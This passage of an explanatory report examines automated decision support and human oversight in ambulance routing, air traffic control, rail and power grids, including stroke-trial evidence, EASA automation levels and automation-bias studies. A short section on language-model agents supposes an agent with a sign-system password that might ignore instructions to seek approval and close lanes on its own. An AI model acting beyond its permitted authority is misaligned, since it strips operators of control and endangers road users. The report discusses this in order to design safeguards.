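| Median disability after 90 days (0 = no symptoms, 6 = death)* | 3 | 3 |
| Died within 90 days, all patients | 27.3% | 27.2% |

*Among the 949 patients whose stroke was caused by a blocked artery.

Patients on each route were more likely to get the treatment that route was meant to speed up, but average outcomes were similar. The odds ratio for less disability was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.29), and the investigators stopped the trial early because they were unlikely to find a difference.

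Some patients did worse than the trial's average result suggests. They had a bleed in the brain, which the crew could not distinguish from a clot at the roadside. *Effect of Bypassing the Closest Stroke Center in Patients with Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (2023) covers 302 of them, more than a fifth of everyone in the trial. Those who went straight to the specialist centre ended up more disabled than those who went to the nearest hospital (odds ratio for a better outcome 0.63, confidence interval 0.41 to 0.96). They also had more medical complications during the first journey, 22.6% compared with 5.6%. More of them died, 48.9% compared with 37.6%, although this difference could be due to chance. A routing tool that estimates only the probability of a blocked artery does not account for the risk to patients with a bleed.

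A smaller Danish trial weakly suggests the opposite. Behrndtz, Blauenfeldt and colleagues (2023), in *Transport Strategy in Patients With Suspected Acute Large Vessel Occlusion Stroke*, found an odds ratio of 1.42 in favour of going directly to the specialist centre, but the interval of 0.72 to 2.82 is consistent with harm as well as a large benefit. The trial enrolled 171 of a planned 600 patients, partly because two specialist centres withdrew over the extra work of taking patients directly. A routing tool would create the same capacity problem if it sent everyone to the same place.

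A tool built on driving and transfer times alone could send too many patients past the nearer hospital. In the Danish data, the drive took 27 minutes to the near hospital and 58 minutes to the centre. Patients who needed a transfer spent 67 minutes at the first hospital and another 55 on the road. With these times, the formula gives a break-even probability of 31/122, or about 25%. However, the first hospital had already examined the transferred patients, so their thrombectomy began within 16 minutes of reaching the centre, compared with 61 minutes for patients who came directly. Going directly brought thrombectomy forward by only 35 minutes and delayed thrombolysis by 30. Based on when treatment started, the break-even probability is 30/65, or about 46%. This estimate is rough because many patients need both treatments.

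Elsewhere, the transfer may delay treatment far more. *Impact of interhospital transfer vs. direct admission on acute ischemic stroke patients* cites a model in which a detour of less than 20 miles started thrombectomy 94 minutes sooner and delayed the drug by only 7 minutes. A later analysis of RACECAT, cited in *CATalyze-AI*, also suggested that direct transport may be better where the local hospital is slow. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Latest evidence on transfer efficiency and patient outcomes in mothership versus drip-and-ship*, pooled 28 studies and found that patients who went directly were more often independent after 90 days. But none of the 28 randomised the destination, so the patients who went directly may have differed from the others from the start.

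The current US guideline, the American Heart Association's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026), gives different advice for different areas. Where local hospitals give thrombolysis well and transfers run smoothly, it finds no benefit in driving to a centre 45 to 60 minutes away. Elsewhere, crews may reasonably consider the longer drive, as long as it won't make the patient too late for thrombolysis. A routing tool would need data on how well each hospital performs, and a tool that works in one region could give bad advice in another.

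Çalışır tried to map the right choice with a simulation that also included ambulances carrying a scanner. No option reached a 95% probability of being best at any combination of driving time and diagnosis. Most of the variation in outcomes came from the probability of a blocked artery, so better diagnosis in the ambulance would probably improve routing more than better traffic data. Çalışır presents the model as a way to frame the question, not as a rule for crews.

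### Why a wrong hospital is worse than a wrong station

A patient taken to the wrong hospital loses time from the first minute, which is not true of most mistakes in pre-positioning. If the crew learns of the mistake halfway, it can turn round, but the patient has already lost the time spent driving.

Patients are unlikely to notice a poor choice of hospital. They may be unconscious, and even an alert patient probably does not know which hospital has a cardiologist free. A long wait for an ambulance is easier to detect because the caller rings again.

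The crew usually hands the patient over and leaves for the next call, and it may be months before anyone knows how well she has recovered. Even then, nobody knows how she would have done at another hospital. RACECAT followed 1,401 patients for 90 days and found no clear difference in average outcomes between the two routes, so an ambulance service is unlikely to spot a bad routing rule by reviewing its own cases.

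Errors about capacity can also affect many patients at once. Suppose the specialist unit in the example closes at six in the evening, but the data feed lists it as open until nine. If four crews an hour follow the recommendation, twelve patients reach suitable care an average of 23 minutes later than if they had gone to the near hospital. When a paramedic misjudges a patient, the next crew may judge better, but an error in the feed gives every crew the same wrong answer. That answer also looks right to each crew because their colleagues are driving to the same place.

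The feed can mislead crews even if it was correct a few minutes earlier. If five crews see the same free bed and all drive to it, four will find it taken. Requiring the hospital's agreement for each patient, as SAVE-R does, guards against this if the person who agrees has checked the unit itself and isn't relying on the same out-of-date feed.

A cyberattack can close a hospital to ambulances without warning. In September 2020, ransomware disabled the computer systems of Düsseldorf's university hospital in Germany, and the hospital stopped taking emergency patients. An ambulance crew had to take a critically ill 78-year-old woman to Wuppertal, about 30 kilometres away. Her treatment started roughly an hour late, and she died. Prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide but could not establish that the delay had caused her death, because she was already so ill. Routine reviews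 are unlikely to determine whether a diversion harmed a patient when prosecutors could not do so in a full criminal investigation.

In that case the ambulance service knew that the hospital was closed. An attack that also froze the hospital's capacity feed would be more dangerous, because the last message a routing tool received might still read "open". The software should therefore show how old each hospital's information is and treat it as unknown after a few minutes. Crews also need a way to reach the hospital that does not use the same network.

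### What it costs to do without the tool

There is still a serious case for using these tools, because crews already choose hospitals under pressure and with patchy information. Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac emergency in which paramedics under high stress still performed well-practised checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. A ranked list of open hospitals could help most when the crew has little attention to spare.

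The search for a hospital can also take a long time. In South Korea, the emergency control centre selected a hospital for crews 1,197 times between February and late August 2024, up from 519 in the same period of 2023 (Asia Business Daily's *Increase in "Find an Emergency Room" Requests to 119 Amid ER Overcrowding*). In Japan, the average time from the emergency call to the handover to a doctor was 44.6 minutes in 2024, about five minutes longer than in 2019 (Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *マイナ救急の全国展開をはじめとする救急体制の確保・充実*). Nearly 35 of those minutes came after the ambulance had reached the patient. They include treatment and driving, but also any time wasted on requests that hospitals refused.

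Suppose that crews choose the worse hospital for 150 of every 1,000 severe patients without a tool and for 110 with one (again, invented figures). If a service with 1,000 such patients a year refuses the tool, 40 more of them go to the worse hospital. Even if a stale feed misdirected twelve patients one evening every year, 28 fewer patients a year would go to the worse hospital with the tool. Only the twelve misdirected by the feed would make the news, which may tempt a service to be more cautious than its patients' interests justify.

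This argument depends on the tool being good, and nobody has yet shown that any of the recommenders described above sends more patients to the right hospital. The argument also applies to some of a tool's functions more than others. The least disputed benefit comes from telling the crew which units are open and telling the hospital who is coming, as in Koriyama and Gyeonggi. A service could start with these two functions, neither of which requires the software to rank anything.

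If the software ranks the hospitals, the crew should be able to see what would change the ranking, such as a road delay or a closed unit. Before the ambulance passes the nearer hospital, someone at the specialist unit should confirm that the unit can treat this patient now. If both hospitals lie in the same direction, the crew can set off while waiting for the answer. Otherwise the call delays departure, and whether a delay of a minute or two is justified depends on how often the call would find the unit closed. For suspected strokes in areas like rural Catalonia, where the trials have not found one route better than the other, the ranking should follow the protocol local doctors have agreed, and the software should not present an expected difference of a few minutes as a reason to override it.

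## Transport and power control: when the machine acts without waiting for approval

An ambulance crew can refuse the hospital that software suggests, and a call to check the choice takes a minute or two. Power grid operators can have far less time. When lightning short-circuits a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the fault and circuit breakers disconnect the line, normally within about a tenth of a second, before anyone in the control room could read an alarm. But control room staff also plan for the next day's overloads, with hours to spare, so a rule about approval has to fit the action as well as the industry.

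### EASA's levels, applied to airspace

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), sorts AI applications into four levels by the relationship between the system and its user. Level 0 is background analysis with no link to decisions, level 1 is assistance, level 2 is cooperation or collaboration between human and machine, and level 3 is advanced automation. A non-binding concept paper gives the details. In Issue 02, published in March 2024, EASA split the upper levels in two and set out how much authority the user keeps at each. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June, extending the guidance to level 3.

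Dividing airspace is a good example because software could take over any share of the work. Each controller handles a region called a sector, and a supervisor decides when to split a busy sector or merge quiet ones. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that the supervisor has no integrated software for this and relies on information scattered across several platforms. The examples in the last column are invented.

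| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses data in the background | Not applicable | Cleans the day's radar records for an archive |
| 1A | Helps the user gather and analyse information | Full | Forecasts the number of aircraft in each sector |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Full | Lists three ways to split a crowded sector |
| 2A | Acts, while the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full | Redraws the boundaries once the supervisor picks a plan |
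| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares the work with the user | Partial | Merges quiet sectors while the supervisor deals with a storm |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can step in after an alert | Limited | Runs all the sectors and alerts a remote supervisor if it runs short of controllers |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Runs all the sectors with no supervisor |

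EASA's level 2A includes both systems that wait for approval and systems that act without it. One system at this level carries out a plan the user has chosen, while another decides to continue a landing unless the pilot intervenes. If the user is distracted for two minutes, the first does nothing and the second continues the landing. These are different degrees of automation on the ten-point scale by Parasuraman and his co-authors, whose four stages EASA built on. An operator who hears that a product is "level 2A" still has to ask whether it waits for approval.

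EASA also sets a system's level at the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and tells applicants to assume the higher level if in doubt. A sector planner that only makes suggestions by day but changes boundaries by itself at night would therefore be classified at its night-time level at all times.

EASA sets a separate assurance level according to the harm a failure could cause, and this determines how much evidence a developer must provide. A high-level system isn't necessarily very dangerous, so a traffic forecast at level 1A could need more evidence than a level 3B drone that photographs an empty field.

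Binding rules for level 3, the top level, are some way off. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the rules EASA first proposed in November 2025 cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and that EASA had not yet responded to comments in September 2026. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of Proposed Issue 03, describes two substitutes for continuous human monitoring at level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate, independent system monitors it.

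Neither fully replaces the supervisor. A remote supervisor who hears nothing may assume that nothing is wrong, as a call-taker may when no cardiac arrest alert appears. A monitoring system avoids the problem of boredom, but somebody has to show that it detects what it should.

### How designers would share the work

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) uses three modes instead of EASA's levels. In the first, AI informs or advises and people carry out every action. In the second, people and AI both make decisions and act. In the third, AI runs whole functions by itself and the operator decides how to combine them. Staff from Dutch, French and Swiss network operators helped write the framework. Several of its authors also worked with Mussi.

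The electricity example is the furthest along, and it stays in the first mode. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a control room for a high-voltage network, identifies lines that may become congested up to 24 hours ahead. It gives the operator several plans to prevent this, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The operator has to compare the plans and carry out the one she prefers. Comparing them is harder to do without thinking than clicking "accept" on a single recommendation.

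Leyli-abadi and colleagues want the tool to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone gives it more authority. It does not yet estimate its own uncertainty. They also suggest letting operators enter their own plans for comparison, and alerting operators when the tool recommends a remedy that is new to them. These ideas are sensible, but the framework is conceptual and includes no measurements of how well operators perform with the tool.

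Mussi and colleagues describe a version of the second mode in rail. A dispatcher and an AI assistant both monitor the traffic, and each can propose or check changes to a late train's speed, route or platform. Suppose the dispatcher holds a freight train so that an express can pass, just as the software slows the express to keep it behind the freight train. Either decision would have worked alone, but together they delay both trains. Leyli-abadi and colleagues therefore require two-way communication about who is doing what and when. EASA's simpler rule for its own teaming levels is that a task can belong to the person or the system, but not to both at once.

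The third mode removes that confusion by giving the whole job to the software, which detects a problem on the railway, decides what to do and does it. Supervisors review its performance and adjust its settings, such as which trains have priority and how late a train must be before the software reacts. They approve a policy, and the software may then make hundreds of decisions under it that no supervisor sees.

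Mussi and colleagues describe a similar range for airspace sectors. The software may make recommendations, act once the supervisor consents, or act alone and leave people to revise the plan afterwards. The last option looks like EASA's level 3, because at level 2 the user must be able to intervene in every decision or action.

Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how far people can oversee such systems. They also point out that current decision-support tools often add monotonous monitoring, which makes operators less engaged. The third mode could worsen this disengagement. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that people must be able to take back detailed control if the system develops a fault. An operator who has made few decisions all week might then have to make dozens in 15 minutes.

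### How much time an approval needs

The grid engineers' idea of a "last time to decide" shows when approval is practical. Mussi and colleagues calculate it by taking the deadline and subtracting the time that the action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will heat up and disconnect automatically 20 minutes after an alarm, and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output. The operator must then decide within 8 minutes. (All the times in the table are invented except the last row, which gives a typical order of magnitude.)

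| Situation | Time until the deadline | Time the action needs | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload forecast for tomorrow morning | 15 hours | 1 hour | 14 hours |
| Overload alarm, relieved by a power station | 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Overload alarm, relieved by a battery | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 19 minutes |
| Short circuit | About 0.1 seconds | Nearly all of it | None |

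If the operator needs 3 minutes to check a plan, she can check two in the 8 minutes available, which is enough on most days. If three lines overload together, she finishes the third check after 9 minutes, which is too late. With the battery, she would have time for six checks. A grid company that wants people to approve these actions may therefore do better to buy faster remedies than to press operators to decide faster.

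The case in the last row leaves no time for approval, and no purchase can change that. Aircraft on a collision course present a similar problem, though on a scale of seconds. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that gives the crews of two converging aircraft instructions to climb or descend, usually well under a minute before they would collide. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, but they don't wait for a controller to approve it.

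In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while the aircraft's collision-avoidance system was signalling a climb. The crew obeyed the controller. The other aircraft was also descending, as its system had directed, and the two collided, killing 71 people. Under international rules, crews must now follow the system even if a controller says otherwise.

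### What takes the place of approval

Requiring a person to approve every action, as Intrado recommends for emergency dispatch, would make both the grid and the aircraft less safe, which is the best argument against applying such a rule everywhere. Protective relays act without human approval thousands of times a year, and nobody seriously proposes requiring it.

People trust relays because they can test them and because relays can do so little. A simple relay measures the current, compares it with a setting and opens a circuit breaker if the current is too high. An engineer can feed it a test current and check that it trips at the right value. It can't shut down a power station or raise its own limit when demand is high. People supervise the conditions in which the relay works instead of each action. Engineers choose the setting and decide when to take the relay out of service, and operators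 usually decide whether it's safe to reconnect a line that stays off.

Even so, a relay can do harm while working as intended. When it disconnects a line, the power moves to other lines, which may then overload and disconnect too. Leyli-abadi and colleagues warn that congestion can start a cascade of failures ending in a large blackout. Testing a relay on a bench won't reveal this risk, so engineers also have to study how its setting affects the whole network.

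People can also make the difficult choices in advance. If a large power station fails and the grid's frequency falls too far, relays cut off blocks of customers to prevent a general blackout. There is no time then to discuss who should lose power, so engineers settle the order beforehand, and they can leave out the lines that supply hospitals.

### Why learned systems have a weaker claim

The argument from relays is hard to apply to a system that has learned from data. EASA said in Issue 02 that it would initially accept no learned components at the top two of the four software assurance levels for air traffic services, because there was little operational experience with its guidance and some of the methods for showing that a system meets the hardest requirements did not exist yet. It would accept unsupervised learning, in which the training data include no correct answers, only at the lowest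 level. The guidance covered only models that stop learning before approval, since a model that keeps changing is no longer the one the regulator examined.

A rough calculation shows why the verification is so hard. If each of 30 trains on a stretch of railway can be on time, slightly late or very late, there are 3^30, or about 206 trillion, combinations. A computer checking a million per second would need six and a half years, even ignoring the weather, broken signals and the number of passengers on each train. Engineers can skip most of these cases for a simple rule because they know how it behaves between the points they test, but a neural network may make different decisions in two nearly identical situations.

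According to mefby, EASA concedes in Proposed Issue 03 that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system. It asks developers to define the conditions in which the system may operate and to manage the remaining uncertainty. This approach is reasonable, but it provides weaker assurance than an engineer can give for a relay with one threshold.

Supporters of automation could fairly answer that nobody has checked a human dispatcher against 206 trillion combinations either, and that dispatchers get tired and make mistakes that software would not. If a learned system causes fewer deaths than a dispatcher does, requiring the dispatcher's approval leads to more deaths. EASA seems to take this argument seriously. According to mefby, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than normal, but never where a failure would be catastrophic.

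The comparison with people has limits, however. A flawed model, like a faulty hospital feed, repeats the same mistake for everyone who relies on it. Improvement is also hard to demonstrate when accidents are rare. A railway that has one serious accident in ten years can't tell from a first year without one whether its new software has halved the risk.

Speed and verification also conflict less than the relay example suggests. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, from the partnership that develops Europe's future air traffic system, states that simple tasks can be highly automated without AI, and that more complex ones are expected to need it. Many functions that are too fast for human approval are simple enough to run without machine learning. Rescheduling a region's trains may well need machine learning, but it usually leaves a few minutes for someone to check the plan. The difficult cases are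 both fast and complex, and a service should not assume that a control problem is one of them just because a vendor says so.

### Putting limits around the model

Designers can also keep a learned system away from decisions that could kill someone. On railways, interlocking prevents signallers from setting two conflicting routes, and it applies the same rules whether a person or a program sets the route. With interlocking in place, a poor choice by a learned dispatcher usually delays a train rather than causing a collision. A separate device that blocks conflicting green lights can contain a learned traffic-light controller, which the EU may class as high-risk, in the same way.

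Mussi and colleagues similarly propose building human-devised safety constraints into AI systems. They also describe a network's physical and legal limits as a safe envelope that applies to both people and machines. A grid operator could simulate each switching plan automatically and block any that would overload another line.

These limits protect only against the dangers somebody wrote into them. The interlocking won't stop software from holding a crowded train in a hot tunnel for an hour so that three other trains arrive on time. In airspace, the danger is often a controller's workload, which is much harder to measure than the current in a wire. A sector plan can meet every numerical limit and still give a tired controller more work than she can manage.

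EASA has a useful principle for how much evidence is needed about the AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool needs to be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. A control room could apply the same principle by checking its software's actions or demanding strong evidence about the system. An approval does not count as a check if nobody has time to think about it.

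### Language models with access to the controls

The authority given to a language-model agent is easy to overlook. Such an agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can look things up or carry out tasks. Suppose a motorway control centre uses one to read crash reports and draft messages for the electronic signs, and an operator reads each draft before posting it. To save time at night, the centre then gives the agent a password for the sign system. The agent can now close a lane without an operator's approval, even though the model and the messages are the same.

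Under EASA's rule about the highest capability, the centre should treat the agent as one that acts without waiting for approval, even if its instructions say to ask first. Those instructions are a weaker safeguard than withholding a password, because the agent may not follow them. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 brings language models within EASA's framework and cautiously leaves open the use of off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their function may be.

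The agent's permissions in a trial also determine what the results mean. If an operator approved every message, the trial measured the quality of the drafts. It can't show how often a message about the wrong junction would have reached drivers without her approval, unless the centre recorded each draft before she corrected it. To judge claims about such an agent, readers need to know whether it could change anything on the road or only recommend changes to someone who could.

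The centre could still let the agent act within narrow limits, for example by choosing which approved warning to show on signs near a crash that a camera has confirmed. Closing or reopening a lane would need an operator, because a mistake can put traffic into the path of a recovery crew.

### When a crisis takes the system outside its limits

Software may be least reliable in a crisis, when overworked staff are most tempted to give it more authority. For example, a flood that closes three railway lines at once may be unlike anything in the software's training data.

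One solution is for the system to hand over early. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier design for an AI grid assistant that warns operators in advance when it has little confidence in its own actions. The warning must leave operators enough time to catch up. In the power station example, the operator had 8 minutes to decide after the overload alarm. If she needs 10 minutes to understand a situation that the software has been managing, the warning must come at least 2 minutes before that alarm. The design also depends on the software estimating its confidence accurately, because an overconfident model would give no warning.

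A limit is safer if people can check it themselves. In Issue 02, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system should operate, including weather and geography, and to plan for times when it performs badly. For example, a railway could approve its rescheduling software for use only when no more than two lines are closed. If flooding closes a third, a supervisor who doesn't understand the neural network can still tell that the software is no longer approved for use.

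The fast protective functions should stay on throughout, since people can't replace them. Decisions about which towns lose power or which trains to evacuate first should go back to people, unless people have already set the order. The railway also has to decide what happens in the minutes after the software stops. Trains already moving might continue to the next station safe from the water, with no new departures until a dispatcher has taken over.

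## What a human check needs in order to catch errors

Most dispatch and hospital-routing tools leave some time for human verification, in which a person checks the output before it takes effect. A dispatcher who clicks "accept" has approved a suggestion, but she has verified it only if she compared it with other information and was free to refuse it.

### The conditions for a real check

Suppose a tool suggests low priority for a man who has fainted. To catch an error, the call-taker needs information from outside the tool, such as the caller's answer when she asks how the man is breathing, because the tool's summary may have left that out. She needs time to ask, and she needs to know that the "snoring" a caller describes may be the gasping of someone whose heart has stopped. She also needs the authority to raise the priority without being penalized, even if the man turns out to be fine.

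Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time for a check or requires a source of information separate from the tool, so a dispatch centre has to work out both for itself.

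*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, takes four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, real power to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning that she is trying to reduce the risk and not just to clear the queue. The paper adds that she needs enough time, training and expertise.

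Formal authority to overrule a tool can mean little in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to decide how much help each job seeker got. Advisers could overrule it, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A dispatch centre can check whether it discourages overrides by looking at what happened to the last person who overruled the software and was wrong.

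An emergency service can also test whether call-takers take enough time to check a suggested priority. If asking about breathing takes 20 seconds and call-takers usually accept the suggestion within 5, they usually aren't asking about breathing first. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises organisations to treat the system as if it were acting autonomously.

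### How many errors get past the checker

The rate of uncaught errors is the tool's error rate multiplied by the probability that the person misses an error the tool has made. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and a checker working alone errs in 5%, the rate of uncaught errors is 0.1%, or 10 in every 10,000 cases, only if the checker also misses 5% of the tool's errors.

That is right only if the checker's mistakes are independent of the tool's, which they rarely are. A misleading description of symptoms can lead both to the same error, and a wrong answer already on the screen may stop the checker from looking further.

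Engineers have long faced the same problem with people who check each other's work. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The handbook gives five formulas for the probability that a second task fails once the first has failed. In these formulas, N is the probability that the second task would fail on its own, here 5%.

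| Dependence | Formula | Checker misses the tool's error | Uncaught errors per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 5% | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 9.8% | 20 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 18.6% | 37 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 52.5% | 105 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 200 |

With high dependence, errors remain in about 1.05% of cases, more than ten times the first estimate. The formula treats the checker as if she went along with the tool's mistake half the time and otherwise checked as well as she would alone.

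Training the checker can therefore help less than making her check more independent. If a course cuts her own error rate from 5% to 1% but dependence stays high, uncaught errors fall only from 105 to 101. If the centre instead reduces dependence to moderate, for example by having her question the caller before she sees the suggestion, uncaught errors fall to 37.

The same reasoning applies to adding a second checker, which EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. The 105 errors fall to about 55 if the second person sees the first one's approval and relies on it just as heavily, but to about 5 if she is fully independent. EDPS distinguishes reviewing a colleague's decision from assessing the case in parallel without knowing what the colleague decided. The AI Act generally requires two people to verify matches separately when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric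 data, but it has no such rule for dispatch.

These formulas are engineering conventions, not measurements of AI oversight. Swain and Guttmann intended them for nuclear power plants, and an analyst has to judge the level of dependence. The table shows how much a safety claim relies on that judgement, but a dispatch centre can't use it to find its real error rate.

The calculation also leaves out the errors a checker can introduce. The tool in the example is right in 9,800 of the 10,000 cases. If the checker wrongly overrules it in 2% of those, she adds 196 errors, almost as many as the 200 she is there to catch.

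### What people do when the advice is wrong

Experiments give some idea of how often people miss a tool's errors, but most recent ones come from hospitals. The closest to emergency work is *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), in which 35 clinicians from six US hospital systems decided whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They listened to a description of each case for about 90 seconds and then had a 30-second countdown to decide. In half of the cases, the screen showed recommendations after the description, and the researchers had made a quarter of them wrong.

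The clinicians saw wrong advice in 71 decisions and got 34 of them wrong. This error count overstates automation bias, because in 26 of the 34 they had chosen the wrong answer before the advice appeared. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice. When correct advice followed a wrong answer, they switched to the right answer in only 15 of 66 decisions.

Answering first therefore seems to protect people from bad advice, but it also makes good advice less useful. The clinicians were more often right with information and recommendations than with no support (odds ratio 1.80, confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). But they were not clearly more accurate when the recommendations were correct than when they were incorrect, so it's hard to say how much the recommendations helped. Participants also worried that ignoring the AI could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal trouble,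 and one trainee surgeon expected to be more afraid to go against it in real time.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, found people much better at catching errors. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctor chose doses of two treatments, saw the AI's recommendation, then chose again. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included.

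The doctors were under no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have made the doctors look better at stopping errors than they would be in practice. Even in these favourable conditions, the doctors neither stopped nor escalated 8% of the unsafe recommendations, and they said they would stop 29% of the safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation does no harm if the doctor's own dose is also safe, but it reduces the tool's benefit.

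The half of the doctors who provided usable eye-tracking data looked no more at the patient's monitor or chart after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They may have been comparing the AI's dose with the one they had just chosen. A dispatcher who sees the software's suggestion before hearing the caller has no answer of her own to compare it with.

Subtler errors are harder to catch. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study, based on real cases, in which 259 US clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure. On the questions that were hardest for the AI, the clinicians' treatment decisions were wrong 38% of the time without it and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions, nearly all of which were wrong. With N at 38%, the THERP formulas give an error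 rate of 47% for moderate dependence and 69% for high dependence, so the observed 50% is close to moderate dependence. Other experiments would give different results.

In an older study of 27 radiologists, the effect was far larger. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues first showed them ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which built trust, and then 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it, so a service can't rely on experience alone.

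*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to detect an increase. It did seem to make the errors more severe. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall.

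Differences between participants may explain part of this variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers judging matters they knew little about, while all four of the others used experts on tasks that suited them. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so expertise and motivation can't be the whole explanation.

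Showing an explanation on the screen does not reliably help people catch a tool's errors. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate.

Airport security software measures how often screeners miss weapons by inserting fictional ones into X-ray images of luggage. It tells the screener at once whether she caught each one. A dispatch centre could measure how often staff miss wrong suggestions in a similar way, by adding some to recorded calls replayed in training. It should also count how often staff reject correct suggestions, because someone who rejects nearly everything would also catch most of the errors. The results would be better evidence than any of the THERP levels, although staff who know they are in training may be more alert than on a real night shift.

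### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In a 2022 paper, he reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. The policies therefore give flawed tools undeserved legitimacy, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person in charge. That person also takes the blame when something goes wrong, even though she had little chance of correcting the decision.

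The dependence calculation shows how this could happen in a purchase. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and its vendor assumes that an independent checker will miss 5% of those errors, leaving errors in 0.5% of cases. A second tool is wrong in 1% of cases and has no checker. The first tool looks twice as safe, but if its checker is highly dependent, errors remain in 5.25% of cases, about five times as many as with the second.

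Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it uses the tool. The public would also have a chance to review the plan. The burden of proof belongs with the agency, because a service that would not run a tool without a human check should know how many of the tool's errors that check catches.

EDPS accepts much of the criticism. It warns that relying on operators as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems, but still recommends oversight as one measure among several. The legal scholar Johann Laux has proposed "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be wrong or biased. For example, organisations would rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish tests of how well oversight performs, and people affected could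 go to court. EDPS notes Laux's caution that these measures would not make AI systems free of risk. They might still fail if everyone involved shares the same bias.

Santoro goes further in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, arguing that a late human override is often too slow and inconsistent to be a reliable safeguard in a crisis, and that safeguards belong in the design. If police dispatch software keeps sending officers to minority neighbourhoods because of biased data, overruling one recommendation at a time doesn't fix the data. He adds that if responders use a cue systematically, developers should build it into the model.

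He is right about errors that repeat. But dispatchers also know some one-off facts, such as the equipment fault that Welsh critical-care staff had heard about but no database contained. A designer can't build into the tool a fact that arises an hour before the call. The intensive-care doctors also caught most of the dangerous doses, so a human check can be worth having even if it is not a good reason to accept a bad tool.

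### Sending only some cases to a person

A service that cannot check every output carefully can use selective review, which concentrates on the cases where a check helps most. A simple rule is to send a case to a person if p × s × c is greater than r, where p is the chance that the tool is wrong, s is the share of its errors that the person catches, c is the harm from an uncaught error and r is the burden of the review.

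In a hypothetical example, a review takes two minutes and catches half of the tool's errors. The centre would give up 10,000 minutes of staff time to prevent a missed cardiac arrest, but only 10 to prevent a misfiled noise complaint. It should therefore review a possible arrest whenever p, the chance that the tool is wrong, is above 0.04%, and a noise complaint only when p is above 40%. A case can be worth reviewing because the tool is uncertain or because a mistake would be serious.

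Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, apply the idea within a single case. An AI assesses every factor that matters to a decision, and a person assesses only a few. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about a factor is β² × V, where V is the variation in human judgements that the AI's assessments cannot predict and β is how strongly that variation bears on the outcome.

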